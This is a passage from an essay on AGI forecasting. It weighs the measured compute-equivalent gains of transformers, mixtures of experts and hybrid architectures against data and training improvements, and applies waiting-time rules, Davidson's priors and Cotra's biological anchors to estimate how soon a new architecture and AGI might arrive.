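The same calculation gives a different result for Patel's view that models can't learn lastingly on the job. That weakness has little to do with proving a theorem over a few months, so the chance of such a proof if Patel is right might be 4%. The probability of Patel's view then falls only from 50% to 44%. The numbers are invented, but they show why the year's results should greatly weaken the claim that LLMs merely recombine what they have read, and barely affect the claim that they can't learn from experience as an employee does.

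The predictions that can be scored are also a biased sample. A forecast about a benchmark or a proof is easy to settle because a program can mark the result, but developers can train a model on exactly those tasks, using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. So predictions of limits tend to be most likely to fail when they have a clear outcome, and a long list of failed predictions is weaker evidence about work a program can't mark than it appears to be. Williams raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

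Revenue is a partial exception, because customers pay for work that no program has graded. According to Todd, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Much of that revenue presumably comes from programming, which is among the easiest kinds of work to check, so a breakdown by type of task would be more informative than the total.

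## How much a change of architecture has been worth

Researchers try to isolate a new architecture's contribution by measuring how much compute it saves. Forecasts and revenue show little about that contribution because they reflect everything developers do.

### Compute-equivalent gain

A new method's compute-equivalent gain is how many times as much compute the old method needs to match its performance. If an old design needs $10^{20}$ FLOP of training to reach a certain prediction error and a new design needs $2.5\times10^{19}$, the gain is 4.

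That figure may hold only at one scale. Suppose the new method does as well with compute $C/f(C)$ as the old method does with $C$. The gain is then $f(C)$, and the improvement is scale-dependent if $f(C)$ changes with $C$. The new design in the example might have a gain of 4 at $10^{20}$ FLOP and 40 at $10^{24}$.

Scaling laws make this more precise. If a design's error above the floor falls as $A\,C^{-\alpha}$, then setting the errors of the old and new designs equal gives

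$$f(C)=k\,C^{\,1-\alpha_{\text{old}}/\alpha_{\text{new}}}$$

where $k$ is a constant. When the exponents are the same, $C$ drops out and the new design saves the same fraction at every scale. When the new design's error falls faster, the gain keeps growing for as long as the two curves hold.

### The estimate from published models

The best-known estimate of past gains comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They collected results for 231 language models and fitted a version of Hoffmann's scaling law in which each weight and each training token counts for more every year:

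$$N_{\text{eff}}=N e^{g_N(Y-Y_0)},\qquad D_{\text{eff}}=D e^{g_D(Y-Y_0)}$$

Here $Y$ is the year of publication, $Y_0$ is a reference year, and $g_N$ and $g_D$ are the yearly rates of improvement. The compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Extrapolating this rate from 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. (Later papers usually date the figure from 2012, when the data begin.) Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so it contributed more than better methods did.

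The transformer lowered the error above the floor by only 4.6%, but error falls so slowly with compute that getting the same reduction from compute alone would have taken 7.2 times as much (interval 3.3 to 45.7). That gain equals nearly two years of progress at the average rate.

The formula assumes that a year of progress helps small and large models by the same factor. Ho and colleagues also tried versions in which the exponents changed over time. These fitted almost as well, so they couldn't tell from their data whether the gains depended on scale. They warned that they had never directly observed a 22,000-fold gain, or even a 10,000-fold one.

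### Testing the changes directly

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested individual changes by training their own models. They started with a transformer of 3.6 million weights, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute the model then needed.

The gains were modest. Newer position encodings gave an improvement by a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function (the simple non-linear step inside each layer) gave a factor of 1.17. Normalisation keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range, and applying it before each layer's main operation instead of after gave a factor of 1.87. AdamW, the usual rule for turning gradients into weight changes, beat a simpler rule by a factor of 1.67. Changing the schedule for the size of the training steps made less than a 5% difference.

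Multiplying such factors together overstates the total. The product for four of the changes implies that a modern transformer should be 3.55 times as efficient as one built roughly to the 2017 design, but the measured figure was 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that older components may have worked better together than they do in a modern network, just as a Model T engine may run better in a Model T than in a modern car.

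*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports a larger combined gain of 3.5 from three improvements to a model with 165 million weights, though from a different baseline. It estimates the transformer's gain at 10 to 50 at large scale, so both studies found that the change of architecture was worth much more than the later refinements they tested.

### From LSTMs to transformers

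Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers of about 1.6 to 29 million weights and LSTMs of about 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text. They estimated the error floor at 1.9. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at an error 3.4 above that floor, and 29 times as efficient at 2.5 above it.

The fitted exponents were 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer. With these exponents, the formula for $f(C)$ gives a gain that grows as $C^{0.28}$, so the gain nearly doubles each time the LSTM's compute grows tenfold. Extrapolated to the compute of 2017, when the transformer appeared, the gain is about 77.

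The transformer built roughly to the 2017 design had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern transformer's 0.093. Even if that difference is real, it would add only a factor of about 1.6 over a hundred-thousand-fold increase in compute. Gundlach and colleagues therefore treat the gains from later refinements as independent of scale.

The one other gain found to grow with scale came from a better split of compute between model size and training data, not from a change of architecture. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2022 that model size and training data should grow at about the same rate. Following the earlier advice wasted little compute on small models but much more on large ones.

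Extrapolated to $1.3\times10^{22}$ FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, the gains come to:

| Change | Gain | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with the 2020 advice on size and data | 352× | 72% |
| Correcting the balance of size and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| All other changes included in the total | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

The shares use logarithms because the gains multiply. At $10^{16}$ FLOP, the total gain may be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law would give over ten years.

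These totals depend on a very long extrapolation. By the $6ND$ rule, the largest transformer run used roughly $2\times10^{17}$ FLOP, about 1/65,000 of the 2023 budget. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% larger or smaller, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even with the curves held fixed at $10^{16}$ FLOP. In an abstract presented at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Gundlach and colleagues gave a total of 6,930, about twice the latest figure. The more dependable finding is that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale and exceeded the gains from the later refinements they tested.

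The experiment's design could also bias the comparison in either direction. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little work on scaling LSTMs, so better settings for the LSTMs might have narrowed the gap. They also trained on passages of only 128 tokens, and longer passages would probably have favoured the transformer, which can look back at any earlier token directly.

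If they are right, the steady progress that Ho and colleagues measured may have come largely from scaling up the transformer. Suppose the transformer is 10 times as efficient as the LSTM at one scale and 100 times as efficient at a larger one. A developer who adopts it and then only buys more chips will appear to make another tenfold algorithmic gain, even though nobody has invented anything new. Gundlach and colleagues' projected series of ever-larger modern transformers improves by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against an ordinary transformer.

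Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises the possibility that a few changes whose benefits depend on scale explain much of the measured gain, and that better data explains most of what people call algorithmic progress.

### Mixture-of-experts designs

The largest of the later architectural gains probably comes from mixtures of experts, in which each token uses only some of the network's weights. Because these models are hard to train well at small scale, Gundlach and colleagues didn't test them and instead took a constant twofold gain from earlier papers.

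Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that found a larger gain, which grew with compute. One estimated a factor of 7 at $10^{22}$ FLOP and the other a factor of 20 at $10^{20}$ FLOP. The studies disagree considerably about the size of the gain, since the higher estimate is for the smaller budget. If the correct figure at 2023 budgets were 7 instead of 2, the total in the table would rise to nearly 12,000, much closer to Ho and colleagues' 22,000.

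That would weaken the claim that architecture has hardly mattered since 2017. It would also mean an important change can keep almost all of the transformer, since a mixture of experts leaves attention unchanged and replaces only the small network in each layer. The change saves compute but requires more memory, because the model still has to store all its weights.

### Data, hardware and architecture

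Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, tried to break down the rest of the progress. He thinks changes to the core learning method since 2018 have made training less than ten times more efficient, a gain of about 30% a year. That includes a factor of up to 3 from mixtures of experts, less than 1.5 from a group of smaller refinements, and about 2 from changes that Gundlach and colleagues left out. He excludes methods that make long context windows practical, which he considers important but couldn't quantify.

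To check his account, he looked at nanochat, a small language model by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat cost $73 seven years later, a difference of roughly 600. Byrnes suggests that this might break down as

$$600=6\times5\times2.5\times8$$

with 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning methods, 2.5 for software that makes fuller use of the chips, and 8 for better data. Both models are transformers, so none of the saving came from replacing the architecture. The breakdown is mostly a guess, and Byrnes says he has no experience of training LLMs. A low figure for learning methods also suits his wider view that researchers quickly get close to the best that any one approach can do.

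A contest to train a small GPT-2-style model as fast as possible provides some independent evidence. Gundlach estimates in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* that efficiency with model size and data held fixed improved about 1.6-fold a year from 2019 to 2026, or roughly 30-fold in total. That is several times Byrnes's figure for learning methods. Some of the contest's tricks probably wouldn't work in larger models, but Gundlach also thinks his earlier experiments probably missed some real improvements. He found no strong sign that the contest's gains grew with scale.

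Dario Amodei's estimate is much higher. He guessed in 2025 that efficiency improved about fourfold a year. Byrnes suspects that some of this counts the same progress twice. When a company buys more chips, its software may at first use only 40% of their capacity, down from 60% before. Engineers who restore it to 60% have made a 1.5-fold gain, but an outsider would see only that the company had bought more compute. This is a plausible source of error, though Amodei can see Anthropic figures that Byrnes can't.

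Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured the contribution of data more directly. They trained a model for every combination of seven public model designs and seven collections of training text from 2019 to 2025. With $10^{19}$ FLOP, going from the 2019 text to the 2025 text gave a gain of 12.0. Going from GPT-2's design to that of OLMo-2, a more recent open model, gave 3.7. The two gains were largely independent of each other.

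But these models were tiny, and Patel and Han expect careful data selection to matter less in large ones, which can absorb much more mediocre text. They also point out that many of the model improvements were meant to let developers train huge networks without running out of memory or having the training fail, rather than to save calculations.

The choice of test matters too. Patel and Han scored their models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. Models trained on a collection that contains patents, computer code and medical papers did much worse than models trained on the older collection of web pages linked from Reddit. The difference probably depends less on the quality of the text than on how closely it resembles the test. Gundlach adds that GPT-2 was trained on the same text many times, which is inefficient. He would attribute a gain of only 2 to 4 to the quality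 of newer data, and the rest to using data better.

### State-space and hybrid models

None of these studies compares the transformer with the designs that might replace it. That comparison requires training both on the same data with the same budget, which few developers have done at large scale.

Roger Waleffe and colleagues at NVIDIA compared architectures at a much larger scale in 2024, using models with 8 billion weights and up to 3.5 trillion training tokens. The largest training runs used about $1.7\times10^{23}$ FLOP each, nearly a million times as much as the largest run by Gundlach and colleagues. Mamba models without attention matched or beat the transformer on many tests, but did worse when they had to copy from the text or learn from examples in it, as their fixed-size memory would suggest. A hybrid in which only 7% of the layers used attention beat the transformer on all 12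 standard tests, by an average of 2.65 percentage points.

In 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI compared full attention with Kimi Linear, a hybrid that has three layers with a fixed-size memory for every attention layer. Both versions had 48 billion weights, with 3 billion active for each token. On Moonshot's scaling curves, the hybrid had a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.16. It saved much more when running on long texts, because only a quarter of its layers had to store the keys and values of earlier tokens.

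The Allen Institute for AI found a larger advantage in 2026 with Olmo Hybrid, an open model with 7 billion weights. It closely resembles the institute's Olmo 3 transformer, but replaces the layers that attend only to nearby tokens with layers that have a fixed-size memory. It matched Olmo 3's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49% fewer training tokens. Because the two models are about the same size, this is a roughly twofold gain in training efficiency on this test. The gain may be smaller for other abilities.

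Some of the largest open models of 2026 are hybrids, including Alibaba's Qwen3.5, with 397 billion weights, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, with 120 billion. The design therefore works at this scale, but each model also differs from its rivals in data and training, so we can't tell from their scores what the hybrid layers contributed. MiniMax, another Chinese company, released large hybrids but returned to full attention for its M2 model in late 2025. It said its hybrids had looked fine on standard tests but proved weaker at multi-step reasoning once they were larger.

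In 2025, Maximilian Beck and colleagues compared transformers with xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM, in models of up to 7 billion weights. With the same compute, xLSTM reached lower error. Gundlach and colleagues deliberately used an older kind of LSTM, so their result shows how much the transformer improved on the recurrent networks of its time, but it doesn't rule out further progress with such networks.

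### What prediction error leaves out

Most of these gains are reductions in the compute a model needs to reach a given prediction error, which isn't the same as ability. Pachocki has proposed that laboratories use this error to set shared limits on AI progress. Kaplan replied in December 2026 that prediction error is an excellent research tool but has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

Error as a measure leaves out reinforcement learning, so it can rank two models in the wrong order. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower error than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index, against 149 for o3, according to Kaplan's figures in 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026). A limit based on error would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, although it was the weaker model. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) notes that o3 also scored 22 points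 higher than GPT-4o at roughly the same error.

Compute-equivalent gain in prediction can also miss progress over a longer period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's prediction error changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, even though OpenAI's models learned to reason at length in that time. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to about a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though it also made the models more expensive to run.

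Prediction error can also change for reasons unrelated to ability. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If each token covers more text, it is harder to predict, so the average error per token can rise even if the model is just as capable. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which would give some real text a probability of zero and so have infinite error, but could still be very capable. In his study, Ivanov corrected for differences in tokens and found almost the same trend whether he measured error on web text, code or other material.

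These objections are weaker when researchers compare two architectures trained on the same text with the same tokens. Even then, prediction error may not reflect an important difference. Mamba models predicted text better than transformers but were much worse at finding a number in a phone book.

### A ceiling or a shared bottleneck

Transformers, hybrids and newer recurrent networks perform nearly equally well. This could mean that they are all close to the best any architecture can do, or that something they share, such as the training text, the objective or gradient descent, limits them all.

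The history of the LSTM is a reason to doubt that present designs are near a ceiling. In a large comparison published in 2016, Klaus Greff and colleagues found that none of the common variants clearly improved on the standard LSTM. The transformer arrived the following year and showed that sequence models still had much to gain from a change of architecture. Similar results from closely related designs are weak evidence about a design nobody has tried. This applies to today's hybrids, which are closely related to the transformer because they contain some of its attention layers.

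A low prediction error still leaves room for a large gain from a new architecture. Under Hoffmann's scaling law, halving the gap between a model's prediction error and the lowest possible error takes about 90 times as much compute, so an architecture that halved the gap with no extra compute would have a compute gain of about 90 times. That is larger than the transformer's estimated gain over the LSTM in 2017. The scaling law doesn't show whether such an architecture exists.

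The evidence for a shared bottleneck is better. Patel and Han gained much more from changing the data than from changing the model's design, and reinforcement learning raised o3's score far above GPT-4o's, though the two models had about the same prediction error. Neither gain required a new architecture, so architecture can't have been the only thing limiting the models.

Selection may also explain part of the parity. Developers rarely spend millions of dollars scaling up a design that did badly in small trials, so the large comparisons mostly include designs that had already kept up with the transformer. A design that did poorly at first but improved faster with scale could easily be missing from them.

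Researchers could test how much the shared objective and learning rule matter by training a transformer, a hybrid and a recurrent network with a different objective, or by letting them keep learning during a long task, and then comparing them again. If one design then performed much better than the others, its earlier parity would have come from how researchers trained it. If they still performed alike, the ceiling would become more plausible, although the test would cover only the designs researchers thought to include.

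## How to forecast general intelligence when the architecture is uncertain

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that AGI is not necessarily a long way off, even if today's architectures can't reach it. He asks how big the missing advance is, and how long ago the last advance of that size happened.

Alexander's landmarks in AI are neural networks (1950s), multi-layer networks (1967), modern deep learning (2010), the transformer (2017), chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) and long chains of thought (2024). He thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning. Critics such as LeCun and Marcus usually say the field went wrong with LLMs. If they are right, the missing advance might be about as big as the transformer, which is nine years old, or deep learning, which is sixteen.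 Alexander concludes that even someone who expects a new paradigm should give it a 25% chance of arriving within three to five years.

### A rule for waiting times

These figures come from Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that whatever has lasted for some time will probably last about as long again. Suppose $T$ years separate the last comparable advance from the next one, and $a$ of those years have passed. If we have no idea where in the gap we are, the fraction $a/T$ is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The next advance arrives within $t$ years if $T$ is at most $a+t$, which means that the fraction is at least $a/(a+t)$. Therefore

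$$P(\text{arrival within } t \text{ years})=1-\frac{a}{a+t}=\frac{t}{a+t}$$

The probability reaches one half when $t=a$, so the median wait is nine years for a transformer-sized advance and sixteen years for one the size of deep learning. It reaches one quarter when $t=a/3$, which is three years for the first and a little over five for the second.

The rule also gives a 10% chance that the next transformer-sized advance will take more than 81 years. This is compatible with Alexander's argument, which requires only a substantial chance of an early arrival. Someone who says that AGI can't arrive by the early 2030s because it needs a new architecture has to explain why the next advance should take so much longer than the last few.

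### Which advance to count

The result depends heavily on the starting date. If the reasoning models of 2024 count as a comparable advance, $a$ is 2 and there is a 25% chance of another within eight months. If the right comparison is the multi-layer network of 1967, the chance takes nearly twenty years to reach 25%. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) gives an extreme case in which the count starts when humans emerged, at least 50,000 years ago. The rule then gives only a 2% chance of AGI in the next thousand years, which is a very confident forecast from a method that appears to admit ignorance.

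The next big advance may also not be the one AGI needs. The transformer made language models much more efficient but didn't give them lasting memory, and its successor could transform robotics without solving continual learning. Or AGI may need two advances, and while the rule gives one transformer-sized advance a 31% chance of arriving within four years, it gives two independent ones only a 9% chance of both arriving by then.

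The rule would have forecast badly if applied soon after the transformer appeared. In 2018, when $a$ was 1, it would have given a comparable advance a 50% chance of arriving by 2019 and an 80% chance by 2022. By Alexander's own count, none has arrived yet.

### Counting research and compute as well as years

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) identifies the same fault in a closely related method, Laplace's rule of succession, which treats each year of AI research as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of producing AGI. After 64 years without success, the rule gives a 20% chance of AGI in the 16 years to 2036, the same as $t/(a+t)$. But at the start of AI research in 1956, it would have given a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within ten years.

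Davidson's remedy is to choose a more sensible chance for the first year. If that chance is $1/N$, the simplest version of his method gives

$$P(\text{arrival within } t \text{ years})=\frac{t}{N+a+t-1}$$

Laplace's rule is the case where $N=2$. For AGI, Davidson preferred a value of about 300, based partly on how long other ambitious research projects have taken. This lowered the chance of AGI by 2036 from 20% to 4%. The choice of $N$ also affects forecasts of new architectures. If a successor to the transformer had a one-in-ten chance of arriving in the first year, the median wait from now would be 18 years instead of nine, and the chance of it arriving within three years would be 14%.

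The correction makes early arrival less likely, but counting research effort makes it more likely. A year in which thousands of people work on AI should count for more than a year in the 1960s. Davidson therefore also defined trials as percentage increases in the total research done, or in the compute used to train the largest systems. Because he expected both to grow quickly, his central estimate for AGI by 2036 rose from 4% to 8% when he used research and to 15% when he used compute. His overall estimate was 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%.

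Those estimates deliberately leave out any evidence of how capable AI systems are. Davidson imagined a forecaster, isolated since 1956, who learned each year only how much research had been done and that AGI hadn't arrived. This omission makes the estimates a reasonable starting point, but the capabilities of AI in 2026 are a good reason to move a long way from them.

Suppose that research effort grows by 20% a year and that the chance of an architectural advance depends on total effort. The next three years or so will then contain as much work as the nine years since the transformer, and the median wait for an advance falls from nine years to about three.

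However, the remaining discoveries may be harder. Alexander thinks growing effort usually offsets the growing difficulty, so the time between advances stays roughly constant. He adds that AI research has grown so fast that the next advance will probably come sooner than his rule predicts. This is plausible, but his own landmarks don't show a constant interval. Modern deep learning came 43 years after multi-layer networks, and the transformer came only seven years after that.

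### How biological anchors replace the missing algorithm

To use the waiting-time rule, we have to guess when someone will have the right idea. We could instead estimate when computers will be powerful enough for AGI without that idea. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020. "Transformative" there means having an effect on the world at least as profound as the Industrial Revolution's, which isn't quite the same as AGI.

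Nobody knew how to build such a model, so Cotra compared it with six biological quantities and gave each comparison a weight. The compute figures are medians from Epoch AI's summary of her work.

| Anchor | What training would require | Median compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Roughly the computation of one brain from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | $10^{28}$ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A network of roughly brain size, with feedback after seconds or minutes | $10^{32}$ | 20% |
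| Genome | As many weights as the human genome has bytes, with very slow feedback | $10^{33}$ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A network of roughly brain size, with feedback after hours or days | $3\times10^{34}$ | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same, with feedback after months or years | $10^{37}$ | 15% |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | $10^{41}$ | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor predicts | – | 10% |

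For the anchors based on a brain-sized network, she calculated the training compute as

$$C=F\times H\times KP^{\alpha}$$

$F$ is the computation the model uses per second of experience, which she put at about $10^{16}$ FLOP. $H$ is the horizon, the number of seconds of experience needed to find out whether a change to the model helped. $KP^{\alpha}$ is the number of such tests needed to train a model with $P$ weights. The horizon was her biggest source of uncertainty. A model that learns from each word it predicts needs very little experience per test, but one that learns to run a company might have to wait months to find out whether it did well.

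Cotra then estimated when a developer could afford each amount, allowing for cheaper chips, more efficient algorithms and higher spending. Her median date for transformative AI was about 2050. According to Epoch AI, her distribution put the chance of it arriving at about 8% before 2030 and 78% before 2100.

Cotra also gave zero probability to anything below about $10^{23}$ FLOP, the amount DeepMind used to train AlphaStar to play StarCraft II. If so little compute were enough, she reasoned, some company would probably have built a transformative model already. That makes sense for algorithms that companies know about, but Byrnes thinks an undiscovered one could produce AGI with around $10^{22}$ FLOP. Cotra's estimate is for the algorithms of 2020, so it doesn't contradict his view, but it also isn't much evidence about whether he is right.

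### Whether the anchors still apply to a different algorithm

Yudkowsky objects to the whole method. In his view, the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know, and how much computing power AGI takes at a given level of knowledge. Cotra could extrapolate the first from a graph, but he thinks nobody knows enough about the other two.

He compares the anchors to a forecast based on electricity. The brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would infer that AGI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy so differently. He expects them to use computation just as differently. The roboticist Hans Moravec based a forecast on the brain's computation in 1988, estimating that the brain performs about $10^{13}$ operations a second and that supercomputers would match it by 2010. They did so in 2008, but AGI didn't follow.

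The usual defence of the biological anchors is that they give a rough latest date for transformative AI. If developers could afford to train a transformative model by brute force in 2050, any cheaper method found earlier would only bring the date forward. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agrees that developers will almost certainly not build AI the way the calculation assumes. He still used the calculation to support a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2060 and about two in three by 2100.

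Yudkowsky replies that this bound holds only if the brute-force method would work. He suspected that the GPT architecture, scaled up to the size of a brain, would level off not far beyond GPT-3. That looks wrong now, although he was talking about the training methods of the time, and reinforcement learning contributed a lot to the later gains. Cotra thought there was about a 90% chance that 2020's algorithms would work with no more compute than evolution used, and said 75% was also defensible. The bound is useful to someone who accepts a probability like that, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks gradient descent can't produce AGI at any scale.

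Cheap compute may also make it easier to find the right algorithm. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who points out that more compute lets researchers run more experiments and makes methods that only work at large scale more attractive. On this view, a new paradigm tends to appear soon after researchers have enough compute to experiment with it. The commenter Mark Xu suggests that each algorithm improves with compute only up to a point, and that new algorithms mainly let the improvement continue.

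Moravec's case gives this reply some support. Modern deep learning took off within a few years of the hardware he predicted, so powerful computers helped produce a new paradigm, though not AGI. This is a good reason to raise the probability of a discovery as compute gets cheaper. But it doesn't let us date the discovery, because we don't know how many experiments it would take to find the algorithm.

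Cotra's forecast has proved too slow for a different reason. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, she expected effective compute (physical compute multiplied by efficiency gains) to grow about 3.6-fold a year. John Crox checked a later version of the model against Epoch AI data and found growth of 10.7-fold a year. A trillion-fold increase in effective compute takes nearly 22 years at Cotra's rate and under 12 at the higher rate.

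Most of the error came from Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress, which she based mainly on one study of image recognition and had researched less than the rest of her model. She assumed about 30% a year, and the later estimate was 200%. With the new figures, the later model predicts AGI around 2030. But experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some of that 200% may be the transformer's growing advantage over older designs. In that case, that part depends on continued scaling, and it would be a mistake to expect the same rate if compute growth slowed.

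Alexander judges that no paradigm shift of the kind Yudkowsky expected had happened by 2026. But Yudkowsky also had a reason to expect AGI before 2050 that doesn't depend on such a shift. He reasoned that either deep learning would reach AGI quickly, or researchers would have decades to find something better. A forecast should include both possibilities.

### A mixture forecast

The standard way to include them is to estimate the chance of AGI separately for each possibility and then average, weighting each by how likely it is to be true. The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose there is

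- a 50% chance that the current path suffices, in which case AGI has a 60% chance of arriving within five years;
- a 30% chance that AGI needs one more advance as big as the transformer;
- a 20% chance that it needs one as big as deep learning.

Suppose also that a new design takes one year to scale up and that AGI then follows. Alexander argues that scaling up would be quick. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but developers spent most of that time building larger systems, and they now have the computers. The advance would therefore have to arrive within four years, and the waiting-time rule gives

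$$P=0.5\times0.6+0.3\times\frac{4}{9+4}+0.2\times\frac{4}{16+4}\approx0.30+0.09+0.04=0.43$$

If we rule out the current path, the other two weights become 0.6 and 0.4, and the chance of AGI within five years falls to about 26%. That is a large drop, but 26% is still far too high to ignore. Someone certain that LLMs can't become AGI could therefore reasonably expect AGI to take longer, but would need further reasons to dismiss the possibility of AGI within five years.

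The next table varies the weights. Its last column uses Davidson's correction, with a first-year chance of one in ten for a transformer-sized advance and one in twenty for one the size of deep learning. (Those two values are also guesses.)

| Current path suffices | Transformer-sized advance | Deep-learning-sized advance | AGI within five years | With Davidson's correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
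| 80% | 15% | 5% | 54% | 51% |
| 50% | 30% | 20% | 43% | 38% |
| 20% | 40% | 40% | 32% | 23% |
| 0% | 60% | 40% | 26% | 15% |
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 20% | 10% |

The choice of rule can halve a sceptic's forecast but makes little difference to an optimist's, which comes mostly from the current path. The sceptic's forecast is therefore less reliable, because it depends almost entirely on a rule that uses barely any evidence about AI.

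The example leaves out some possibilities that would change the total. AGI might need several advances, or something much harder than deep learning, and would then have almost no chance of arriving in five years. If we reserve 10% for this and shrink the other weights in proportion, the total falls from 43% to 39%. A better architecture could also speed things up even if the current one is enough. If its arrival is independent of progress on the current path, the chance of AGI when the current architecture is enough rises from 60% to 72%, which raises the total from 43% to about 49%.

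The waiting-time rule also assumes that new paradigms arrive whether or not anyone needs them. Alexander expects laboratories to avoid risky alternatives while scaling still works, and to try the proposals they already have if it stops. He thinks they would find a way forward within a few months. If he is right, 26% is too low for a world in which the current path fails soon. But his view assumes one of the existing proposals would work. Nobody had a ready replacement during the four decades between multi-layer networks and modern deep learning, though there were far fewer researchers then and computers were much slower.

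### How evidence should change the weights

Suppose the current path, if it can produce AGI at all, had a 25% chance of doing so within two years, and two years pass without AGI. The probability that the current path suffices falls only from 50% to 45%, because AGI was unlikely to arrive that soon under any of the three views.

A result that one view predicts and the others don't would be stronger evidence. Suppose models failed Amodei's test by making no progress on long, hard-to-check work, and that this was four times as likely if AGI needs a new architecture as if the current path is enough. The weight on the current path would fall from 50% to 20%, and the five-year forecast from 43% to 33%. The forecast should fall further than that, because the lack of progress would also make a 60% chance within five years look too high even if the current path were enough.

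Evidence could also favor the current path. For example, a model might read the full record of a six-month job and then perform like an experienced employee. That result could be four times as likely if the current path suffices as if it doesn't, which would raise the weight on that view to 80% and the forecast to 53%. A higher score on a test that developers can train for should change the weights much less, because it is likely under most of the views.

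If a new design's advantage over the transformer kept growing over several large increases in compute, the next advance as large as the transformer might already have happened. A forecaster should then estimate how long the new design would take to scale up, instead of using the waiting-time rule.

### Whether AI systems shorten the wait

AI systems that do research could speed up all of this. In 2023 Davidson added AI-driven research to a model based on Cotra's, and its median date for AGI moved from 2053 to 2043, according to Astral Codex Ten. Earlier in 2026 Alexander thought AI-driven research had barely begun to have an effect.

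There is some evidence that AI agents can improve the design of language models. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy let an agent experiment on his small model nanochat for about two days. He reported that it found about 20 useful changes, which also worked in a model with twice as many layers. Together they cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80. That is a good result for two days of unattended work, but the changes were refinements to a transformer and its training.

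In 2025, Yixiu Liu and colleagues built a system of AI agents that proposed new architectures, wrote the code, trained small models and used the results to choose what to try next. In 1,773 experiments, using 20,000 hours of chip time, it found 106 designs that the researchers judged better than the best human designs in their comparison. All 106 were forms of linear attention, a family of designs that people had already invented and that use a fixed-size memory, and the gains were modest. There is no public evidence that any leading model of 2026 uses an architecture that an AI system discovered.

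Searching for architectures suits AI agents in one respect, because a program can measure prediction error automatically. Liu and colleagues' experiments took about 11 hours of chip time each on average, so a large laboratory could run millions. Small experiments might also be enough to reveal a big advance. The transformer clearly beat the LSTM even in Gundlach and colleagues' tiny models, so an agent that tried something like the transformer would probably have noticed the improvement.

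Other improvements are harder to detect this way. Mixtures of experts are difficult to train at small scale, and the weaknesses of MiniMax's hybrids appeared only in larger models. A design for continual learning might show its value only after months of use, without changing prediction error on ordinary text, so someone would first have to invent a good test for it.

Experiments also limit how much faster research can go. Suppose they take up half of the time needed to find a new architecture, and AI makes the other half ten times as fast. Research as a whole then goes

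$$\frac{1}{0.5+0.5/10}\approx1.8$$

times as fast. Four years of research would count as a little over seven, and the chance of AGI within five years if the current path fails would rise from 26% to about 39%. In the full mixture, the total would rise from 43% to about 50%.

Forecasts may overestimate how much LLMs would speed up the search for a new architecture, if AGI needs one. If LLMs can't become AGI because they are bad at forming new concepts, as Byrnes believes, they may also be bad at inventing their replacement. If their main weakness is that they don't retain what they learn on the job, this would hinder the search less, because a laboratory can record every experiment and give the results to the next agent. The speed-up is therefore more likely if LLMs lack lasting memory than if they lack the ability to form new concepts.

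## Whether a new architecture would make capabilities jump

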